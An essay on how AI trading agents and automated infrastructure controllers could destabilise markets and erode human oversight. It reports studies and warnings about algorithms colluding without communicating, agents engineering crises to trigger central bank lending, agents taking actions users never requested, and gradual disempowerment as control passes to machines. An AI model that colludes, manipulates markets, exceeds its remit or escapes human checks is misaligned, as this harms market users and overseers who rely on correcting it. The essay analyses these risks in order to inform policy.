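Something close to this happened in 1987. To limit their losses, large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of following a computer program's instructions to sell share futures as prices fell. On 19 October their selling contributed to a one-day fall of more than 22% in the Dow Jones index. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann note that high-frequency programs contributed by withdrawing from trading at the same time. People can also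 herd without AI. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, many hedge funds follow similar strategies with borrowed money in several countries' government bonds. Selling by some of these funds seems to have helped push up French borrowing costs.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make this herding worse. Firms buy much of their data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and will probably copy whichever designs work best. Smaller banks that can't afford to build their own systems will rent from a handful of suppliers. Firms could then look different from the outside while sharing one view of risk, which Danielsson and Uthemann call a "risk monoculture".

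The economist Raghuram Rajan isn't sure that AI agents will be so alike. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he describes asking three chatbots to write "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly. Two returned different verses and the third returned prose. This is weak evidence about markets, since agents could explain themselves in different styles and still all decide to sell. But Rajan also cites research by Anand and colleagues, in which programs that learn by trial and error coordinated more than language models did. The language models' behaviour was more varied and harder to predict.

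Coordination can also turn into collusion. In simulated markets, algorithms that learn by trial and error have learned to keep prices high without communicating. They typically trade cautiously until the price suggests that a rival has stopped doing so, then trade aggressively for a while to punish everyone. Competition law usually looks for an agreement or an intention, and in these cases there may be neither. Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the outcome instead.

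### The Bank of England's warnings

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, discussed two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned that "deep trading agents" might worsen volatility or collude without being detected, and he said heads of trading would be held responsible. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

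Breeden's speech in June 2026 was more urgent. She said the existing rules, which apply to any technology, "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. If an agent places 100 orders a second and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the firm would need 1,000 people checking at once. Competition also discourages human approval, because a firm that drops it can trade faster than its rivals.

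A firm could instead require approval only for orders above a certain size. Brunnermeier thinks the threshold is hard to set. If it is too high, the agent acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people start approving everything. Even a well-chosen threshold may not help if the person can't understand why the agent wants to make the trade, because their approval then gives the courts somebody to blame without giving anyone more control.

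Breeden therefore asked whether markets with AI agents need guardrails such as "kill switches", which could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown. Exchanges already have similar controls, called circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a sharp fall. In the United States, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before late afternoon halts share trading for 15 minutes.

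A kill switch would be an override in the sense used earlier, but Brunnermeier doubts anyone could use it safely. Trading programs provide most of the market's liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Switching them off during a panic would remove that liquidity and leave firms with half-finished trades meant to protect them from losses. Agents could also learn to exploit an ordinary circuit breaker, for instance by triggering a halt that traps their rivals. He would rather keep a separate market for slower, simpler trading, so people could still trade when the fast market stops. This would make trading somewhat less efficient on normal days, but it would make the threat to switch off the machines more credible.

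Breeden also suggested building public policy aims into the agents' objective functions. For example, a fund's program could maximise profit minus *λ* times the damage its trades do to market stability. Little would change if *λ* were close to zero, but with a large *λ* the program may hold falling shares to steady the market, and the fund's clients, perhaps future pensioners, would pay for that stability. A regulator that chose *λ* would be deciding how much some savers should lose to protect others. The Bank is still running simulations, with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of agents cause herding.

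In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Financial Stability Report described AI agents as increasingly sophisticated and said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control them, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

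In the report's summary, the Bank of England linked these developments most directly to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same technology suppliers. That emphasis seems right for now, because firms already share suppliers, while a crash caused by AI trading agents is still a plausible forecast.

### A model of a financial crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to work out how AI could make crises more likely. Their model has a large number of investors, of whom a share *μ* are AI and the rest are human. After a shock, each must choose whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs once the share of investors who run reaches *θ*, the strength of the financial system (40% if *θ* is 0.4).

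An investor who runs gets 0. An investor who stays pays *c*, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives *b* if there is no crisis, so staying yields *b* − *c* without a crisis and −*c* in one. Each investor sees only a slightly inaccurate signal of *θ* and runs if the signal is low enough.

An investor on the borderline between running and staying doesn't know whether others are more or less worried than she is. In the model, she treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The system survives if that share is below *θ*, so she puts the chance of survival at *θ* and expects staying to pay *θb* − *c*. She is indifferent when this equals zero, which gives the threshold below which a crisis happens:

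*θ\** = *c*/*b*

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, the threshold is 0.5. A system with a strength of 0.45 would survive if most investors stayed, but it collapses because they expect each other to run.

AI enters through speed. An AI investor that tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability *p*. The share of attempted exits that succeed is then (1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*, and the threshold becomes:

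*θ\** = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

The table uses the same costs and assumes that humans get out 60% of the time. The last column also assumes that every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Share of AI investors | Threshold | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 30% |
| Half | 0.4 | 40% |
| All | 0.5 | 50% |

Replacing slow investors with fast ones makes the system more fragile, even if nobody becomes greedier or more fearful. Better information leaves the threshold unchanged but makes investors behave more alike, so fewer run from a sound system by mistake and nearly all run from a weak one. If investors also rely heavily on the same public information, the model can have more than one outcome, and a crisis may depend on whether everyone treats the same piece of news as a signal to leave.

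Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse, with crises that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours. The formula supports only part of this, because it doesn't model time and its investors choose only once. It also leaves out bargain hunters, who buy when others sell. Rajan asks whether AI might play that role by acting rationally while people panic.

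The danger is also not specific to AI. If *p* is 1, humans get out as easily as machines, so the share of AI makes no difference. Anything that speeds up human exits has the same effect. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, many of them through phones and computers.

Danielsson and Uthemann's proposed remedy would give machines more authority. They want central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount, because officials may be too slow. If the central bank is known to stop falls at 10%, trading agents gain nothing from a strategy that profits only after a fall of 20%. The central bank's own AI could also query private firms' systems about how they would respond to a planned intervention, and repeat this until the responses stopped changing.

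Automatic lending would resemble the relays that cut off preselected customers when a grid's frequency drops, except that officials would choose in advance whom to rescue and with how much public money. It could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Brunnermeier warns that clever agents might arrange a crisis to force the central bank to lend, even to insolvent firms. If they knew the trigger, they would know exactly how far prices had to fall.

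### Which official tasks suit a machine

In an earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the same two economists, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), considered what AI could do for the authorities themselves. They propose six questions to ask about any task. Four of them separate routine supervision, such as checking for fraud or poor risk management, from dealing with a systemic crisis.

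| Question | Routine supervision | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Yes, plenty | No, crises are rare and each is different |
| Do the rules stay the same? | Mostly | No, they change during the crisis |
| Are the objectives clear? | Usually | No, "ensure financial stability" is too vague |
| Would a mistake be catastrophic? | Rarely | Possibly |

The remaining questions are whether the authority can decide alone and whether anyone can be held responsible for mistakes. A supervisor can usually fine a bank for bad record-keeping on its own, but rescuing a bank tends to involve ministers, courts and sometimes foreign governments. If a regulator's AI punishes a firm and can't explain why, the firm may struggle to challenge the decision and a judge may struggle to review it.

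A typical rich country suffers a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so an AI would have few examples to learn from. More data wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. From the 1960s, many economists relied on an apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When governments tried to exploit it, workers and firms adjusted their wages and prices, and inflation rose without a lasting fall in unemployment. An AI trained on the earlier data would have learned a pattern that disappeared once governments acted on it. Politicians' reactions are even harder to learn, since politicians often don't know what they will do until a crisis arrives.

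Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will take over increasingly high-level functions "by stealth", even if authorities want to proceed cautiously. AI first does well at tasks that suit it. Because people come to trust it and it saves money, they give it harder tasks, eventually including some that its past success doesn't show it can do. Limiting AI to an advisory role may not prevent this. If officials depend on its advice in an emergency and can't follow its reasoning, the AI may in effect be making the decisions.

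Central banks have started along this path, though quite openly. Breeden wants AI to transform how they monitor risk, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its members would interact. People would still decide how to respond to the results. But an official who overruled the simulation and was wrong would have much more explaining to do than one who had followed it, and that difference alone could give the simulation considerable power in practice.

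### What it would mean for a machine to set interest rates

Setting an interest rate needs very little computing power. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that roughly matched what the US Federal Reserve had been doing:

*i* = 2 + *p* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the central bank's interest rate and *p* is now inflation, both in per cent. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. The first 2 is the interest rate, after inflation, that Taylor assumed for an economy in balance. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% below its sustainable level, the rule gives:

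*i* = 2 + 4 + 0.5(4 − 2) + 0.5(−2) = 2 + 4 + 1 − 1 = 6

High inflation is a reason to raise the interest rate and the weak economy is a reason to lower it, and in this case the two adjustments cancel out. Different weights, or a different estimate of the output gap, would produce a different rate.

| Version of the rule | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| Taylor's weights | 6% |
| Weight on output raised from 0.5 to 1 | 5% |
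| Weight on the inflation gap raised from 0.5 to 1 | 7% |
| Taylor's weights, but with an estimated output gap of −4 | 5% |

The output weight expresses a choice between inflation and jobs. At an interest rate of 5%, businesses borrow and hire more than at 6%, but prices are likely to rise faster. A household with a $200,000 variable-rate loan pays about $2,000 less a year if its own rate is also a full point lower. A pensioner on a fixed income may prefer 6%. As with the weights for power cuts, data can't settle whether the household or the pensioner should matter more.

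The table also shows that it could be hard to check why a machine chose a particular rate. It could arrive at 5% because it gives more weight to jobs or because it estimates that the economy is weaker than officials believe. Nobody can measure the output gap directly, so the public couldn't tell which from the published rate. A voter might accept a machine's technical estimate and still object to its giving jobs twice the weight.

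If a legislature or central bank fixes the formula and a program fills in the numbers, people still choose between inflation and jobs. If the program also chooses how much weight to give each, it is making a political decision that legislatures now commonly delegate to an independent central bank. Such a program would also be difficult to train because it would have few past decisions to learn from. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so it has made fewer than 300 scheduled decisions since Taylor published his rule, whereas a payment company may process that many transactions in a second.

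A central bank also needs people to believe it will follow its rule. It directly controls only a short-term rate, while the rates on mortgages and business loans depend largely on what investors expect it to do later. If investors expect it to raise rates, long-term borrowing becomes more expensive before it does so. Brunnermeier describes this as recruiting the market. It works best when the central bank and investors understand each other.

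### Central banks among AI traders

Brunnermeier presented his paper in August 2026 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. His main concern was that AI traders might understand central banks much better than central banks understand them, which he calls "asymmetric understanding". AI traders can be trained on speeches, minutes and decades of decisions, but officials may be unable to translate an agent's strategy into terms they can use. He compared this to a 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, in which experts took one of AlphaGo's moves for a mistake and realised only later how strong it was.

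Traders with this advantage could gain power over policy. If investors borrow so heavily that a rate rise would cause a crash, a central bank may have to keep rates low even when inflation is too high. Brunnermeier calls this financial dominance. He fears that AI agents could cause it deliberately, or by coordinating in ways that nobody can detect. They would then have de facto power over interest rates, which nobody had authorized them to set.

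He suggested several ways to prepare:

- Central banks could follow strict, simple rules, because every refinement gives a cleverer opponent something to exploit.
- They could be less open about their plans. Since agents would soon work out any hidden pattern, the only reliable uncertainty would come from acting at random within announced limits.
- They could rely less on markets, for example by trading directly in long-term bonds or directing credit to particular borrowers.
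- Supervisors could have access to more capable AI than the firms they oversee.

These ideas would affect the public in different ways. A simple rule is easier for voters to understand and harder for traders to exploit. Random decisions would be much harder to defend. An official could tell a family whose mortgage payment had risen why the bank drew lots, but not why the draw went against them. Directing credit would involve central banks more deeply in politics, because they would choose which industries or households could borrow cheaply.

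Brunnermeier also raised the idea of holding two news conferences, one for people and one for machines, though he thought it would only partly help. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reported that central bankers there were more concerned with the immediate effects of AI. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said papers that present such stark alternatives could encourage a good discussion. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, talked mainly about productivity and jobs. Brunnermeier described his scenario as extreme and said AI's benefits would probably outweigh its risks.

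Rajan questioned whether the contest would be between humans and AI, since central banks will have AI too. He also doubted that human traders are much easier to understand or control than AI. Regulators already make banks hold capital against losses, require collateral for loans and limit how much firms can borrow. A bank with enough capital can survive a trader's bad decision even if nobody finds out why the trader made it. Rajan thought more drastic changes would need more experience and debate.

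## How running a service can turn into ruling through it

Rajan argued that regulators can limit what a trader does without understanding it. That works only while someone can still impose the limit. If people slowly lost the ability to check a machine that runs a service, or to manage without it, the machine could gain de facto power over the service's users without anyone granting it a right to rule. Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that AI will take over financial supervision "by stealth" is one version of this worry. The general version has six steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

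| Link | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decisions come faster than people can review them | Shown |
| Rivals who automate gain an advantage | Strong for trading, weaker for monopolies such as grids |
| Staff lose the skill to run the system by hand | Some, mostly from medicine and aviation |
| Other services come to depend on it | Shown for older software, partly a forecast for AI |
| People stop using the override | Shown for some users, mixed for experts |
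| Those who write the objective function settle what officials used to settle | Shown for credit and online platforms, mostly a forecast for utilities |

### More decisions than anyone can check

Suppose the software in a water utility's control room adjusts pumps and valves 900 times an hour, and an operator needs two minutes to examine each adjustment properly. She can examine 30 an hour, or 3.3% of them. The other 870 take effect unexamined, and the utility would need 30 operators on every shift to examine all 900.

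Suppose also that 1% of the adjustments are harmful, which makes 72 in an eight-hour shift. If she picks adjustments at random, she will see two or three of the harmful ones. She does better if the software shows her the 30 an hour with the lowest confidence scores. If these include two-thirds of the harmful ones, she sees 48. The other 24 were wrong but had high confidence scores, so nothing brings them to her attention.

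She could also stop examining individual adjustments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Engineers have supervised protective relays from over the loop for decades. This works because a relay's setting is fixed, so an engineer who checks it knows how the relay should respond to every later fault. But a controller that keeps learning may change its rule after someone has checked it.

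### The pressure to let go

A company could slow its machine down enough for people to keep up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that do this will lose out to competitors. The paper describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI. They expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight could fall too far behind to survive.

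Trading already works much like this, but a regional grid operator is different because no rival can take its customers. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* does list competitive pressure, along with operational demands and the promise of efficiency, among the reasons utilities and transport systems are adopting AI faster than their usual planning and testing cycle allows. But the pressure on a monopoly comes mainly from budgets and from regulators who compare its costs with those of other regions. A regulator can relieve that pressure by letting the utility charge customers for the extra staff.

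Common rules can also remove the advantage of cutting people out. Regulators require at least two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. Such rules are harder to establish between countries, which have no common regulator. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to give AI more power partly because they fear that rival governments will do so first.

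### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with rare emergencies. These emergencies are the hardest part of the job, and people now face them with less practice.

Some recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

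Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less help from the automation. Their hand flying was mostly still good, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and working out which step came next. Running a grid by hand is mostly mental work of this sort, so operators who rely on automation may lose the skills they would need to take over.

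Skills can also disappear before the machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a utility expects to automate a job in 2030, it has little reason to start training someone for it in 2027, and a young engineer has little reason to apply. Regular practice on simulators can preserve skills, but it costs money every year and helps only when the machine fails, so it is tempting to cut.

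### When other services come to depend on it

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky describe AI as becoming essential to managing America's energy grid, transport and communications. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. *Load-Bearing* also predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

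Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now, since a faulty AI model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility might cut off the water. They want safeguards in place before changes become too difficult and expensive.

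Automation can get harder to reverse over time. Suppose a power utility needs 20 trained operators to run its network by hand. When it installs an AI controller, it still has all 20 and can switch the controller off the same day. Ten years later it has eight, and training another 12 would take two years. Meanwhile, the water company has given up its spare storage because the controller reliably supplies power for pumping at night, and the railway has planned its timetable around the controller. The utility's contract still lets it switch the controller off at any time, but doing so would now disrupt power, water and rail services.

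Few utilities are in that position with AI. They still use it mostly for advice, so a grid operator that lost it would work more slowly and waste more fuel but could carry on. Utilities depend much more on older software, as the operators in Ohio discovered in 2003 when their alarm system failed. The Carnegie study's account of AI is therefore partly a description and partly a warning, and its advice assumes there is still time to act.

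### Do people still overrule the machine?

Governments have often responded to worries about automatic decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Green thought the policies could do harm, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame to junior staff. Green proposed institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval.

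Newer experiments show which mistakes people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. They also flagged fewer figures as wrong if they then had to supply the right one. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

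An unfair plan for power cuts most resembles the errors that people caught 31% of the time, because every number in it may be correct. If the operator at the water utility checked adjustments at random and recognised 31% of the harmful ones she saw, she would stop fewer than one of the 72 in a shift.

Asking people to approve every action is only a partial safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately approved about 40% of those seven. Another group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something,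 and about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, but when asked, participants usually said yes.

Some people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Others kept the prompts but couldn't tell what they were approving, for example when a short command ran a script whose contents they hadn't seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

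Control room operators may do better than this, because they know the system and have to answer for their mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some other studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

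Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved them across an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, which is only about 7% of all assessments. Still, when the advice changed an expert's mind, it did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the errors larger.

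*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found that both followed wrong advice at similarly low rates, 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment couldn't measure how often people fail to act because a machine gives no warning, which is a danger for an operator who has only a veto.

People can also overrule a machine often and still be poor overseers. In a European Commission study, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. The Commission reports that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) adds that they largely ignored the advice, in line with their own discriminatory preferences. By contrast, TechRepublic's *Recruiters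 Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an American experiment in which people mostly did as the AI suggested. A utility would learn little about how well its operators oversee a machine by counting how often they override it.

People don't always overrule machines less as time passes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to the recommendations of a new tool that scored defendants' risk, then drifted back towards their old habits. Those judges had years of experience from before the tool, but people who have only ever worked with a machine have no old habits to return to. An hour-long experiment can't show what they will do after ten years.

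### Who settles the question instead

If nobody corrects a machine's decisions, the weights in its objective function matter more. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that on online platforms, the owners' business priorities determine those weights. They argue that hierarchy persists in such systems but has become harder to see.

Their example of American credit shows why that matters. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used categories such as sex and marital status, and they "redlined" poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods by treating them as bad risks. This was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map and campaign against it. After the law banned this, lenders turned to individual scores, and some later used machine learning with signals such as how full people keep their phone batteries. The new methods avoid blatant discrimination, but people who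 are refused a loan now find it hard to learn why, and harder to find others with the same complaint.

This can happen without AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe a case from nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

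Something similar could happen at a utility. Suppose a public commission used to vote on which districts would lose power first in a shortage. Now it approves only a general aim, to minimise the cost of power cuts, and engineers enter the cost for each district. The engineers are then making the commission's old decision, though nobody took it from the commissioners. This leaves open whether the engineers' employer has become the real ruler.

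In many places, however, officials left that decision to the operators. In those places, writing down the weights could give the public more control than it had before, provided the utility publishes them.

### Would governments still need people?

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole states. They argue that governments serve their citizens because elections and public consultations give people direct influence, and because governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they may refuse if the orders are bad enough.

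Kulveit and colleagues compare a future run by AI with today's "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI produced most of a country's income and did most of the work in its offices and security forces, its government could similarly become independent of its people. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws mean.

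Suppose a president wants to cut power to a city where people are protesting. Today, engineers would have to carry out the order, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. If software ran the whole grid, the president would need only one person willing to change the weight the software gives the city. Some people see this as an advantage. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a Programmable Mutter essay about the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal bureaucracy, Farrell describes a school of thought that holds that officials should respond mainly to the people at the top, and that AI is useful because it overcomes officials' resistance.

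This is the most speculative step in the argument. Oil states are an imperfect guide, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state does need. Every state so far has needed the work or military service of many of its people, so we can't tell from history how well votes alone would protect them.

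### Where the chain might break

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one let technology drive events and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. In August 2020, for example, an algorithm in England lowered about 40% of the exam grades that teachers had proposed for school leavers. Students protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them.

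Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from AI will counter resistance by using their money to influence government and public opinion. The English case suggests that resistance is likely to succeed when the harm is easy to identify and the government has an alternative. Every student received the bad news on the same morning, knew which algorithm was responsible and had a teacher's grade to compare with the result. A household that loses power slightly more often than its neighbours has none of these advantages. The government could also switch to the teachers' grades that same week.

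Farrell and Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of work, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy", because officials at every level have to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. As with the outage costs, optimisation can't show how much weight each goal should get. Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models do well on average at the expense of unusual cases, which are often the ones where an official's judgement matters most. They make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear, and that people will fight over them more.

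The point about weights holds however capable AI becomes. It is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could take the politics out of government, but a weaker one to the causal chain, which doesn't require the machine to weigh competing goals correctly. A dispatch program divides a shortage whether or not its outage costs are defensible, and those costs stay in force if nobody revisits them. Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to expect that people will keep arguing about such choices, but the farmers in Chicago argued too and had trouble explaining what was wrong.

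Speed and independence aren't enough to make a machine a ruler. Autopilots and relays have acted without human approval for decades, and nobody thinks they rule anyone. An autopilot follows a course the crew chose, and the pilot can switch it off and fly by hand. It also has no conflict between passengers to settle, because they all want to reach the same airport.

The relays that disconnect customers in an emergency come closer to ruling. But the engineers who chose those customers can explain their choice, and can move the relays to other circuits next month. Suppose instead that a learning controller kept changing which customers to disconnect, that no one at the utility could explain its choices, and that switching it off would make three other services fail. Customers would lose power just as they do now, but nobody could tell them why or reconnect them.

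## Rule by machines, or democracy with better tools?

If a utility's learning controller could cut off customers and nobody could reconnect them, those customers would have good reason to say that it ruled them. The utility's engineers might answer that it was only a tool for carrying out a policy. Both descriptions have serious defenders, who often have the same kinds of system in mind.

### The argument that machines would rule

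The argument has four premises:

1. Automatic systems settle how burdens and benefits fall on a population.
2. Their decisions bind people, because nobody can leave.
3. Citizens neither choose the systems' aims nor can reverse their decisions.
4. Whoever does all this to a population rules it.

If all four are true, these systems rule the people who depend on them. The machines don't have to be conscious or want power. The argument concerns only de facto power, so it could be sound even if no machine had any right to rule. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, raises a similar worry, but bases it on the difficulty of understanding how such systems reason.

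The premise about burdens is the safest. The dispatch program that put the whole of the invented shortage on C needed only simple arithmetic.

The premise about leaving holds more for some people than for others. A household that can afford solar panels and a large battery can come close to leaving the grid, while a tenant in a flat usually can't. When richer customers leave, fewer people remain to pay for the same power lines, so the tenant's bill may go up. A shopper can easily leave an online marketplace, but a small shop that finds all its customers there would lose them if it left.

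The truth of the premise about aims varies most from one system to another. Alnemr, in *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut*, objects that algorithmic decisions bypass the deliberation through which citizens should make public decisions. Diez and Beer (2026), in *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, make a similar complaint about the systems that states use to gather information and act on it. Private firms such as Palantir built most of these systems, "under objectives no public ever authorized". Diez and Beer add that public ownership wouldn't be enough if people still couldn't see or contest the design. For example, a city can own its grid even though no councillor has opened the settings file that contains the outage costs. But the premise is false of the Colorado River cuts, because the states negotiated those in public.

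The last premise is too broad because it also covers droughts, which don't rule anyone. A drought determines who suffers, and the people living through it may be unable to leave, choose its effects or reverse them. Food prices in a competitive market are a harder case, since they can determine who eats well although no one sets them. To exclude droughts, the premise must add that ruling means applying norms, or rules about how to treat people, that could have been different. The dispatch program meets this condition because somebody chose C's outage cost and could have chosen a higher one. But that person's choice also makes it less obvious that the program is the one ruling.

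### The case for better tools

People who see these systems as tools usually accept that the systems divide burdens and benefits, but deny that citizens have lost control of the aims. In their view, an elected parliament or council decides what it wants, and a machine carries it out more faithfully than officials would because it can't be bribed and has no relatives to favor. Albania's government hopes to end corruption and bias by having an AI choose the suppliers for all public contracts. It has announced this plan for contracts worth more than $1 billion a year, according to *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, an essay by the law professor Michael Livermore in The Regulatory Review.

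The lawyer Jamie Susskind sees no objection in principle to using digital systems to manage a city's electricity or pay benefits if they can do so better than a bureaucracy. In an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *When Intelligent Machines Enter Politics*, he writes that he would rather receive a payment on time from a faceless system than late from "a friendly but incompetent official".

Citizens might also gain new ways to take part. Susskind describes people voting on several policies a day by phone, or lending their vote on some subjects to others they trust, which is known as liquid democracy. A utility could do something simpler and let residents try different rules for power cuts on its website, and see the results, before the council approved a plan. A resident of area C would learn that a 15% limit on anyone's losses would reduce her area's share of the cuts from 100 MW to 45 MW.

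Some of the more ambitious ideas would give citizens less control than they seem to offer. Susskind discusses a suggestion by the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos that AI systems could vote on each citizen's behalf hundreds or thousands of times a day, using data about her life and values. Checking 1,000 votes at a minute each would take her almost 17 hours, so she would have little idea how the system had cast most of them.

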